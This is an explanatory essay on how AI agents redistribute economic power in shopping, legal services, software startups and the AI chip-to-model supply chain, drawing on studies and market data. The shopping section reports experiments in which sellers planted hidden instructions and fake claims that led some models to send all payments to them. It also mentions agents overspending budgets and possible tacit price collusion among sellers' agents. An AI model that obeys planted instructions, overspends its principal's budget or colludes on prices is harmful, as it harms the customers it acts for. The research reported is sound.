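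The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them suitable businesses, but they did worse with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' gain by almost a third with OpenAI's GPT-5 and by about two thirds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see, and tended to accept the first acceptable offer. Making the first offer gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. If real agents behave this way, sellers will compete to reply quickly, and a company that controls the order of offers can sell that advantage much as stores sell search placement today.

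The researchers also tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake popularity and instructions hidden in a business's messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while some weaker or older models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses under the strongest attacks. Manipulation can therefore badly hurt customers with weaker models, but a model that resists it well isn't necessarily good at searching a long list.

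Shopping can involve bargaining as well as choosing among posted prices. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over 100 real products, including electronics, cars and homes. The seller's agent knew what the product had cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Against a strong opponent, weaker selling agents earned up to 14% less profit, and weaker buying agents paid about 2% more, or $400 on a $20,000 car. Some buyers' agents also exceeded their budgets or accepted the asking price, though they were supposed to bargain.

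In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted, then wrote listings and bargained without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the items afterwards.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each. On average, Opus sold items for about $2.70 more than Haiku and bought them for about $2.50 less. These differences weren't small, since many items cost less than $20. Yet people with Haiku rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did.

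The participants were colleagues trading secondhand goods, and a professional seller might have exploited a weak agent much more. Worryingly, those with weak agents didn't notice their disadvantage, and people who don't know they are overpaying have no reason to switch agents. Cheaper everyday models let more people afford agents, but shoppers may not know which model is bargaining for them.

All four experiments used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 2025. Today's models are much better at long tasks, and the simplest errors have probably become rarer. But better models don't necessarily remove the gap between buyers, because bargaining results depend on how an agent compares with its opponent. A shopper whose agent improves can still get a worse deal than before if the seller's agent improves more.

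### Will agents replace the gatekeeper?

Agents could disperse power by making it easy for shoppers to look beyond the first store. Someone who makes good kettles and sells them on her own website could reach buyers who would never have found her otherwise. Shoppers could leave Amazon for one purchase without learning how another store works, and sellers could spend money on quality instead of placement.

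However, a small seller still needs agents to choose her products, and a few popular models may choose for millions of people. She also has to deliver quickly. An agent looking for the cheapest reliable kettle that can arrive by tomorrow morning may keep choosing Amazon because its warehouses allow fast delivery. This would be fair if Amazon offered the best deal, but Amazon would keep most of its power.

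The argument that agents will create a new gatekeeper relies on the fact that people often keep whatever is already on their phones. This is why Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The owner of a popular agent could sell stores a similar advantage, favor sellers that pay commission, or leave out a store altogether. Shoppers see only a few of the options their agent considered, so bias may be harder to notice than on a page of search results.

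Competition among agents limits this power. Muse, Dots and an agent from the startup Instinct already compete, and a shopper can ask two of them the same question. Collison expects agents that keep acting in the consumer's interest to win. But Project Deal suggests that people may not recognize the better agent, and switching gets harder as an agent learns their sizes, tastes, budget and family's birthdays. Rules that let people transfer this information to a rival agent would help, as would clear disclosure of commissions.

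Cowen adds that sellers' agents might learn to keep prices high together, perhaps without the sellers intending it. Law enforcement would have trouble detecting an agreement that no person had made. Such arrangements tend to break down, so Cowen expects some prices to rise for a while and then fall suddenly.

So far, searching and comparing have become much easier, but goods available for next-day delivery, reliable information about quality and shoppers' trust are still scarce. Amazon owns much of the next-day stock and quality information, while Meta and OpenAI are competing with it for shoppers' trust. Several new agent companies exist, but there is little evidence yet that the number of sellers has grown or that large stores have shrunk. It is also too early to say who will profit, since Meta's fees are still only planned. There is clearer evidence of the power to exclude, which Amazon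 has already used against Muse.

Sellers may end up paying both the online store and the shopping agent. Suppose a seller now pays Amazon $6 in commission and $4 for advertising on a $40 kettle. If agents make the advertising unnecessary but charge the seller $3 per sale, the seller saves only $1. For the seller to save more, agents would have to compete for sellers as well as shoppers, or shoppers would have to buy directly from the maker often enough that Amazon has to lower its commission.

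## Legal services

Companies and individuals hire lawyers largely for knowledge they lack, so if AI made that knowledge cheap, they might be able to do without the lawyer. The economist Luis Garicano examines this possibility in *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization*, a paper for a conference that Brookings (2026) held in September. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, he hypothesizes that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift work to the organizations that now buy it.

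Specialists are cheaper partly because they use the same knowledge many times. If learning German employment law costs $50,000, a law firm that uses the knowledge on 100 cases spends $500 per case, while a company that needs it twice spends $25,000. If AI cuts the cost of learning to $1,000, the law firm spends $10 per case and the company $500. The law firm is still cheaper, but its advantage has shrunk from $24,500 to $490 per case, and the company may prefer to keep the work in-house for convenience.

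Law firms can also use AI to cut their prices, so the make-or-buy threshold could move either way. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in American data on individuals, companies and law firms.

### Going to court without a lawyer

Americans have had the right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789, but few plaintiffs outside prison use it. A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which is hard to write without training because it has to explain why the court can hear the case and which law the other side broke.

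In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or give up. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 20% of the time and spends $4,000 worth of effort on the paperwork. Then people with claims above about $16,700 hire a lawyer and everyone else gives up. If AI halves the paperwork to $2,000, everyone with a claim between $10,000 and $20,000 does best going to court alone. Most of them would otherwise have given up, but those with claims above $16,700 would have hired a lawyer.

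The share of federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer has risen sharply. Excluding prisoners' petitions, it was between 9.5% and 12.1% from fiscal 2005 to 2022, then reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of these cases rose from about 22,000 to about 41,000 in three years, while cases with lawyers on every side grew by 21%. Household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, though it had already jumped in 2021. These trends are what one would expect if many of the new litigants would otherwise have given up, but national totals can't show what each of them would have done.

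The increase in people suing without a lawyer was largest where they have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% before ChatGPT to 38% in fiscal 2025. That share barely changed in intellectual property cases. California's small-claims courts, where a one-page form is enough, had no increase in filings.

### Did AI cause the increase?

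To separate the effect of AI from other changes in the courts, Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. This difference-in-differences method cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a backlog at one court. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions. Almost all of the increase came after 2023, as the number of people using ChatGPT each week grew from tens of millions to hundreds of millions.

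Prisoners are an awkward comparison group because they already filed more than 90% of their petitions without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) excludes prisoners altogether because they face different incentives and rules. The share of prisoners' petitions filed without a lawyer had also been falling by about 0.2 percentage points a year since well before ChatGPT, which exaggerates the estimated effect. Adjusting for this earlier trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 percentage points.

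The increase is clear even without the prisoners, because the share among everyone else rose by 5.2 points in the same three years. The largest jump Zhang and colleagues found in earlier periods was 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for fiscal 2023 to 2025. But a comparison with prisoners can't rule out some other cause that affected only people outside prison.

Other researchers found nearly the same increase, but they used the same official court records, so their agreement is little evidence of the cause. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 percentage points a year afterwards. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the change. Everyone got access to the same tools at once, so there was no comparable group without them.

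The complaints are more direct evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints written before AI writing tools were common. Cohen-Sasson instead looked for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse, and found signs of AI in 13.9% of complaints written without a court form, after subtracting the share that looked this way before ChatGPT.

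In Cohen-Sasson's data, the average number of filings by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by 55%, so about a third of the later filings are above the earlier level. If the complaints in the sample are typical, AI-written complaints would account for less than half of the increase. The rest could come from people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves, or from causes unrelated to AI. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, but nobody has measured how much.

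### More lawsuits, few wins

Cohen-Sasson found that complaints that look AI-written contained about a third more legal citations per thousand words than other recent complaints, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% compared with 53.6%). The difference in win rates was too small to be meaningful. These figures cover only cases that have ended, and the two groups may differ in other ways. People with weak claims may be more likely to use AI, for example because no lawyer would take their case.

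Levy, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, says people without a lawyer still very rarely win. But if the same small percentage win and nearly twice as many sue, the number of winners nearly doubles. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's results more hopefully, as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court.

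The people who benefit aren't necessarily the poorest. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer who received a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release, according to Cohen-Sasson. A few habitual litigants can't explain the trend, because almost 80% of complaints that looked AI-written came from people who had not appeared in the sample before.

AI makes complaints easier to write, but judges' time is as scarce as before. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases. By mid-2025, the total per court was 158% above its pre-AI average. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships. AI-written job applications cause the same congestion, except that a court can't ignore what it receives. Defendants also have to respond, and many will hire lawyers, so self-represented plaintiffs can create paid legal work.

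### Companies and their in-house lawyers

Garicano's hypothesis is mainly about companies, where Zhang and colleagues found little change. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but only to 29.0% by 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers, although the survey used for this comparison counts AI use anywhere in a business, including in departments unrelated to law.

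In 2024, the in-house share was about three percentage points below the level predicted by the 2010 to 2019 trend, but about two points above the level predicted by the flatter 2016 to 2022 trend. Neither comparison shows a clear break after ChatGPT.

Surveys of companies give a different impression from the employment data. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession cites a 2025 survey in which 65% of corporate legal departments said they had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers fell from 58% to 37%. The survey and the employment data could both be right if existing in-house lawyers are handling more work. *Law firms squeezed as in-house teams learn to do more with less* (Robbie, 2026) reports that in-house teams in Australia are taking back routine work without adding staff.

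In 2025, law firms' revenue from business customers was 5.5% above its earlier trend, after adjusting for legal prices. It should have fallen if companies had taken back a lot of work from law firms and bought nothing else from them. But companies may have handled routine contracts themselves and spent the savings on other legal work. That would support Garicano's hypothesis for some tasks, even though law firms as a group lost no revenue.

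### How a law firm can lose work and raise its price

The most expensive American law firms raised their prices in 2025 despite competition from cheaper firms. Revenue at the Am Law 100, the hundred largest American firms by revenue, grew by 13%. At the 50 of them in a Thomson Reuters sample, hourly rates rose by about 9%, while billable hours grew by only 0.1%. Midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of the year. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and around $600 elsewhere, so a company that moves a 100-hour job from a top firm to a cheaper one could save about $40,000.

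Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on which clients leave. Suppose an expensive firm charges everyone the same price for a job that costs it $400. Forty clients have delicate cases and would pay up to $1,000, while sixty have routine ones and would pay up to $700. A cheaper firm then improves its service with AI and wins 30 of the routine clients.

| Price | Profit before | Profit after 30 clients leave |
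|---|---|---|
| $700 | 100 jobs × $300 = $30,000 | 70 jobs × $300 = $21,000 |
| $1,000 | 40 jobs × $600 = $24,000 | 40 jobs × $600 = $24,000 |

At first the firm earns the most by charging $700. Once half the routine clients have left, it earns more by charging $1,000, even though the other half then leave too. The price rises because the clients who objected most to high prices have already left.

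In the full model, demand falls smoothly as the price rises. If the expensive firm doesn't use AI, its markup over cost in dollars is one divided by the share of work it would lose by charging a dollar more. For example, it charges $250 above cost if it would lose 0.4% of its work, and $500 above cost if it would lose 0.2%. If the firm does use AI, the result is more complicated, because lower costs and a better service for routine clients can push its price in different directions.

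In their model, Zhang and colleagues assume that clients who forbid their lawyers to use AI care less about price. This is plausible, because a company fighting for its survival worries more about mistakes and leaked secrets than about the bill. But they have no data on which clients forbid AI.

Losing price-sensitive clients can't by itself explain why the top firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025. In the example, the firm charges more, but its revenue falls from $70,000 to $40,000 and its profit falls from $30,000 to $24,000. The full model also predicts lower revenue and profit unless the market grows. The top firms must also have benefited from higher demand or had other reasons to raise prices.

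The average price can rise even when no client pays a higher rate. A firm that bills 50 hours at $1,200 and 50 at $800 averages $1,000 an hour. If it loses half of the cheaper hours, the average rises to about $1,067. Published averages don't show how much of the increase came from losing cheaper hours.

Much of the trend also predates AI. The Harvard center reports that profits per lawyer at the Am Law 100 have risen by nearly 54% since 2019, and the firms' revenue was already 10% above trend during the deal boom of 2021. Companies were moving work between law firms long before ChatGPT. Patent and tax work, on which AI did relatively well in one test, had already lost hours by 2022.

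Cheaper law firms seem keener on AI. Among 41 large firms, those rated highest for AI use earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million for those rated lowest. The ratings come from a survey of junior lawyers, and the relationship is fairly weak, but it fits the idea that a firm competing on price has more reason to cut its costs.

### What legal agents can finish

A company can still need a lawyer when an agent gets most of a case right. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, publishes a test in which agents carry out whole legal tasks. In October 2026 the best agent fully completed about 25% of them, up from about 7% in May. In a separate run of the same test, the best general-purpose model met about 83% of the individual requirements. These results are compatible because missing one requirement leaves a task incomplete. If a task has ten requirements and an agent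 has an independent 83% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 16% of the time.

Someone still has to find the remaining errors. A missing date in a lease is easy to spot, but a lawyer may have to go through the whole case again to find a missing argument.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, which publishes three of the legal AI tests they cite, and Yang led the development of those tests. On one of them, no model fully completed any case. Micro1 has some interest in showing that AI still fails its tests, but Harvey's test supports the same conclusion. The findings on courts, employment and revenue don't depend on any of these tests.

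A bigger weakness is that the employment data stop in 2024, well before the agents in the October test existed. The data show that earlier AI did not move many lawyers to client companies, but they don't show whether agents that finish a quarter of tasks, or most of them, will do so. The success rate more than tripled in five months, so Garicano's hypothesis has not yet been properly tested.

### Who has gained

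Drafting and legal research have become cheap, but reliable judgment, clients' trust and judges' time remain scarce. Expensive firms hold much of that trust because of their reputations and long relationships with clients. They also know which terms other companies accepted in earlier deals, which a client can't learn from a chatbot without access to those contracts.

It is less clear whether the industry is becoming more concentrated. In the American Arbitration Association's *Jae Um on Power Rankings, AI, and the New Big Law Tournament*, the analyst Jae Um describes "apex predator" firms that are gaining market share. The top firms' revenue is consistent with this, but hours are growing faster at midsize firms. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* also describes new competition from law firms built around AI, which charge far less for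 routine work, and from in-house teams, which are taking on some of that work.

Most of the profit has gone to the top law firms, but none of them controls access to clients the way Amazon controls access to shoppers. A company that dislikes its law firm's fees can take its next contract to another firm, and it can forbid the firm from using AI on its cases. Individuals have gained a way into court but little power there, because a judge can still dismiss the case and the other side can usually still afford a lawyer.

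## Software and new companies

AI agents are especially good at writing software because they can test their code by running it. Cheap programming could produce many small firms with new products, or let customers write the programs they now buy. It could also strengthen established software firms, which can use the same agents and already have paying customers.

Some programming has become much cheaper. In 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software behind Copilot, its coding agent, in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At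 $250,000 a year per engineer, a team of six would cost $2.25 million over eighteen months.

The $120,000 excludes the pay of the people involved. Rewriting existing software also suits agents unusually well, because engineers can give the old and new programs the same input and compare the results. Someone inventing a product has no old version to compare it with and must also find out whether anybody wants it.

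### More launches, mostly by one person

Product Hunt is a website where people present new apps and other digital products, and visitors vote for their favorites. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches there in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. Annual launches rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT's release, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams.

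Kim and colleagues got the second figure by comparing solo and team launches before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, using the same difference-in-differences method as the legal study. But teams could use ChatGPT too, so the figure measures a change in the mix of launches, not how many launches AI caused. Technology companies were also laying off staff around then, and some of those people may have started their own projects.

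The share of new companies with a single founder rose most in fields where teams had been common, such as financial technology and subscription software. This fits the idea that AI can do some of a co-founder's work, so a programmer who can't design a website or write an advertisement no longer needs a partner who can.

Teams' share of Product Hunt's daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, although their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. The gains were concentrated among teams of more than three people and were largest for those with five or more.

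A two-point fall looks small next to the 90% figure. If solo launches had started at 70% of the total, growing 90% more than team launches would have raised their share above 80%. The two-point figure may be small partly because it averages all launches through July 2025, including the first months after ChatGPT's release.

Self-published books rose from almost nothing to a tenth of bestseller listings, whereas solo founders already held half of Product Hunt's daily top ten before ChatGPT, and their share then fell slightly. But launches rose from about 80 a day in 2022 to 113 in 2023, so the proportion that could reach the top ten fell from about 12% to 9%. Solo products may have improved and still lost places because team products improved more.

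Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, and they don't measure revenue. Five people can ask more friends to vote than one person can. That was true before ChatGPT, but it may matter more now that each launch has more competition.

A product launch doesn't necessarily mean a new firm, either. After ChatGPT's release, 97% of solo launches had no update on Product Hunt within a year, compared with 95% before. Some makers may have improved their products without announcing it there, but Kim and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of more short-lived experiments. Solo founders also began to combine product features in more unusual ways, which suggests they were trying a wider range of ideas.

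An experiment at Procter & Gamble offers more direct evidence on whether AI can replace a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had employees develop product ideas alone or in teams of two, with or without AI. The main result was that individuals with AI did about as well as teams without it, which Goldfarb cites as evidence for decentralization. Kim and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that teams may be better placed to benefit from AI. Participants used models from the GPT-4 generation, which could suggest and draft ideas but couldn't work alone for a day as current agents can. The experiment also covered only idea development by employees of a large company, so it didn't test whether a person working alone could build and sell a product.

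### From launches to firms and jobs

Studies of business formation also find more new firms where AI is more useful. An early version of *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, by Marchesi and Tang, found a significant increase in new American firms in industries where AI could help with more of the work. The 2026 version instead measures how much AI can help with starting a firm. It puts the increase at more than 10%, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), by Esposito and Zhang, two of the economists behind the legal study.

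*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation that takes the same approach, tests three explanations. AI may have made it cheaper to try out a business idea, drawn investors' money into certain industries, or filled gaps in founders' skills. The evidence supported only the first. The new firms were also more likely to survive and grew faster, whereas the makers of many Product Hunt launches seem to have abandoned them.

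Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, used conversations with Anthropic's Claude to estimate what share of each industry's work people do with AI. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms grew about 20% more in industries where this share was above the median than in the others. Founders in the above-median industries tended to come from companies that were adding staff, which is evidence against layoffs having pushed them into starting a business.

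Official data on business applications show a much smaller difference, of 3.8%. A smaller difference would be expected because these data divide the economy into only about 20 sectors, each of which can mix industries that use AI heavily with industries that hardly use it. Many applications are also for businesses that never open or never hire anyone.

Bena and colleagues estimate that startups in exposed industries began with about 25% fewer employees than before. Even with 20% more firms, employment in new firms would then fall by 10%, but they find that it rose by 7%. The number of firms comes from a commercial database and the employment figure from Census data, so the two may not cover the same firms. The evidence that more firms were founded is therefore stronger than the evidence that employment in new firms rose.

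Other studies agree that new companies are smaller, but not on how much smaller.

| Source | Companies compared | Difference in staff |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from INSEAD | venture-backed startups built around AI, and other startups of the same age and industry | 25% smaller |
| Bowen (2026), in *Leaner Startups, More Founders* | businesses founded in 2024 in industries that use AI, and those founded in 2023, after one year | about 6% smaller |

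The second comparison uses data from the payroll company Gusto and covers a less specialized group of businesses, which may explain the smaller difference. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that in China, more firms registered after ChatGPT's release in places where people already had AI skills. Small firms accounted for the entire increase.

Older startups have shrunk too. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that startups with more AI-exposed work cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mostly in junior and implementation jobs. New startups created enough jobs to replace those lost, but not necessarily for the same people. Workers who lost their jobs were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paid work. Investors made smaller investments more often, so founders who need less money may now find it easier to raise.

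None of this is visible yet in payrolls across whole industries. Esposito and Zhang compared American industries through the first quarter of 2026 and found that those more exposed to AI had neither more hiring at new workplaces nor larger job losses at existing ones. They note that AI may have had no effect on payrolls, or may be spreading too slowly for the effect to show. New firms can take a long time to employ a large share of workers. Firms that first hired someone in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998.

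Payrolls also leave out people who work for themselves. The United States had 30.4 million businesses without employees in 2023. Their number grew by 2.1% that year and by 5.1% in 2024. The 2024 increase was 1.56 million businesses, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. But most of these businesses are part-time, and their average receipts were $57,600 in 2023. They include many hairdressers and drivers as well as software developers. The figures are consistent with a boom in solo businesses, but they don't show that AI caused it.

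### A company with almost no employees

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is one of the best-known companies with large revenue and hardly any staff. Matthew Gallagher started it at home in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees, and later brought in his brother. In its first full year it had 250,000 customers, $401 million in sales and a net profit margin of 16.2%, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*, which cites *The New York Times*. It was on course for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026.

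Gallagher used AI to write the website's code and advertising copy, answer customers' questions and connect the company's computer systems. Other companies, not AI agents, prescribe and ship Medvi's drugs. OpenLoop Health handles the medical consultations, and CareValidate manages patients' care and the supply of medicine, according to Telecare Aware's *NY Times' highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber*.

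Medvi has few employees largely because it buys from other companies what a traditional clinic would do itself. Many people work on a Medvi order, nearly all of them employed elsewhere. Medvi kept about $65 million of its $401 million in sales as profit, and the other $336 million went on suppliers, advertising and other costs.

OpenLoop and CareValidate are established suppliers that a competitor could also hire. Medvi owns its brand and whatever Gallagher has learned about finding customers, but it would struggle to operate for even a week if both suppliers withdrew. As long as other companies offer the same services, neither supplier can charge much more than its rivals. But moving 250,000 patients and their prescriptions to new suppliers would take time, which gives the existing ones some bargaining power over Medvi.

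Medvi also depends on regulators. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration announced warning letters to 30 online health companies over false or misleading claims about weight-loss drugs, as Patient Care Online (2026) reported. The agency objected to claims that compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the agency does not approve, were equivalent to approved medicines. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients. A two-person company can use AI to produce thousands of advertisements, but someone still has to check that each one is legal.

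Medvi is good evidence that a tiny firm can handle a great deal of money, but weaker evidence about whether such a firm can last. Others can easily imitate the marketing that made it grow, especially if they have the same AI tools and can hire the same suppliers. Its sales were also high because unusually many people wanted its product, and a founder selling accounting software may find far fewer customers.

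### Will customers write their own software?

Many companies rent software by subscription, for example to run payroll or keep track of customers. If an agent can write such a program in a few days, they may see little reason to keep renting. Investors took this threat seriously in the first quarter of 2026, when an index of American software companies' share prices fell by about 25%, according to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026). Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the fall doesn't prove that customers had stopped paying.

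Klotz argues that the threat to most business software is exaggerated, because writing a program is usually the smaller part of its cost. By a common rule of thumb, 60% to 80% of the money goes to running, fixing, improving and replacing it.

A hypothetical program costs $1 million over its lifetime, of which $300,000 is for writing it and $700,000 for everything afterwards. A software company offers a similar program for $500,000 over the same period.

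| | Writing | Everything afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI cuts the cost of writing by 90% | $30,000 | $700,000 | $730,000 |
| AI also halves the later costs | $30,000 | $350,000 | $380,000 |

If AI makes the program almost free to write but doesn't reduce the later costs, building it still isn't worthwhile. If AI also halves those later costs, building becomes cheaper than buying, unless the seller uses AI to cut its price too. As with the make-or-buy threshold, the choice depends on both the firm's costs and the seller's.

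AI is already reducing these later costs. Agents can fix faults and test changes, and the Copilot rewrite suggests that even replacing a large program is getting cheaper. Klotz wrote in May 2026 that agents are bad at moving complex old systems, because such systems often contain business rules that nobody wrote down. GitHub's engineers presumably knew their own program well, so the rewrite doesn't disprove this. A bank would find it harder to replace a 30-year-old system whose programmers have all retired.

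Responsibility for errors is another reason for companies to keep buying software. If a company writes its own payroll program and the program deducts too little tax, the company has to fix the problem, and the developers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for errors in the code. An established software seller can offer certificates, a record of passing audits and a contract that sets out who pays for certain mistakes. This matters most in regulated industries such as banking and medicine, and much less for simple tools such as a program that books meeting rooms.

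Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, make a similar argument about specialized AI software for fields such as accounting and law. Customers of this software pay partly for a licensed professional's approval, a trail of evidence that will satisfy a court or regulator, and an official record that everyone in the company relies on. A general AI agent can draft the accounts, but the company still needs all three. Klein and Wieczorek likewise expect small specialists to gain ground only where switching away from the system that holds a company's main records is cheap.

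Writing rules into an agent's instructions can also create work later, a problem Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt. For example, a manager might tell an agent to approve invoices under $5,000 unless the supplier is new. Colleagues change the limit several times and add exceptions. Two years later an auditor asks why the agent approved an invoice, and nobody knows which rules applied when it did. Good accounting software would have recorded each change and who authorized it. An in-house program could do this too, but someone in the company would have to plan and maintain it.

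Klotz points out that a company that writes its own software relies on an AI provider instead of a software seller. This dependence is usually weaker, because the company owns the code and can switch to another provider's agent. But the AI provider may see the company's code and business rules as well as its data. The company can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though such models are somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones.

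Klotz concludes that building software makes most sense for simple tools and for programs that distinguish a company from its competitors, such as a delivery firm's route planner. Buying still makes sense for regulated software and for the systems that hold a company's most important records. This is a theoretical argument rather than a study of what companies have done. Further improvements in AI could make building sensible for more kinds of software.

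AI could benefit software customers even if they keep buying instead of building their own. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for a program. Building and maintaining its own version would once have cost $300,000 a year. If AI cuts that cost to $120,000, the company can threaten to leave unless the price falls. A seller could therefore keep all its customers but make less profit. Authors who could self-publish got better terms from publishers in a similar way. Klotz expects software sellers to spend their own AI savings on new features instead of lower prices, but that is harder when customers have a believable alternative.

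### New firms built on a few companies' models

Code, prototypes and basic marketing material have become cheap to produce, but customers' attention, trustworthy records and accountability for mistakes are still scarce. Established software companies have much of all three. A solo founder with a better accounting program still has to persuade a finance department to move ten years of records into it, with no track record and probably no way to pay for a serious error.

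Capable AI models are also scarce, and new firms rarely own one. Bena and colleagues found that only 1.3% of startups whose products depend on generative AI develop models or other basic AI infrastructure. They rated 43.8% of these startups as relying heavily on outside AI providers, 51.0% as relying on them while adding substantial technology or data of their own, and 5.2% as relying on them little. They measured reliance on outside providers in general, so a startup that could easily switch providers would still count as dependent.

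Switching is harder when a startup's customers come through one company's agent. Hydari and Muzaffar describe three ways the agent's owner can weaken a specialized software firm. The owner can build its own version of the firm's product, have its agent choose a competitor's tool first, or learn from how people use the firm's tool. Contracts with business customers often forbid using their data to train AI, but the owner can still see which tools are popular and where they fail. As with shopping agents, shared technical standards don't prevent any of this. In 2023 the software company Wolfram connected its tools to ChatGPT through a plugin, and OpenAI later discontinued plugins.

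The number of small companies has therefore grown faster than their independence. How profit has shifted is less clear. *AI-Native Firms* reports that startups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than other startups but about the same valuations, which works out to about a third more value per employee. But a valuation is an investor's guess about future profit, and part of that profit may go to the model's supplier. A startup that charges $20 a month and pays $8 for AI has $12 left for everything else. If its provider raises the price to $15, the startup has only $5 left, unless it can switch to a cheaper model. AI developers may also start selling similar products themselves, as they already do with coding agents.

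## The AI industry itself, and the step to political power

Every firm that replaces staff or suppliers with agents becomes a customer of the AI industry. A law office and a kettle maker may depend on the same model, running on the same brand of chip in the same data center. The power this gives the AI industry depends on how many alternatives buyers have at each stage, from chips to finished applications.

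### Few firms at almost every stage

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture nearly all the leading AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Cloud companies install the chips in data centers and rent them to AI developers, who train models and sell access to the models.

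| Stage | Largest firms | Rough combined share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing chips to order | TSMC | 70% |
| AI chips for data centers | Nvidia | 80% or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly 100% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% |
| Models, by what businesses spend | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 88% |

These are estimates, and the one for Nvidia depends on whether it counts chips cloud companies design for themselves. The model shares come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Only the applications stage has thousands of firms, because a founder can start selling an application within weeks, while a new chip factory takes years to build and costs tens of billions of dollars.

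So far, profit margins have been highest near the start of the chain. Nvidia made an operating profit of about 60 cents on each dollar of sales in its financial year to January 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic made about 10 cents in the first half of 2026, not counting the cost of the shares it gives employees as pay. But margins in this industry change quickly. A year earlier, Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure alone.

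### High fixed costs

*AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) points out that an AI model costs a lot to develop and relatively little to offer to one more user. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on improving its models and $60 a year on serving each user. Its total annual cost is $120 per user if it has 100 million users, but $660 if it has 10 million. A developer with 10 million users therefore has to charge far more than one with 100 million, lose money or find a cheaper way to build its models.

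However, serving users costs an AI developer more than it costs an ordinary software company. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of this spending is fixed in the short run, because the company reserves capacity long before it knows how much it will need.

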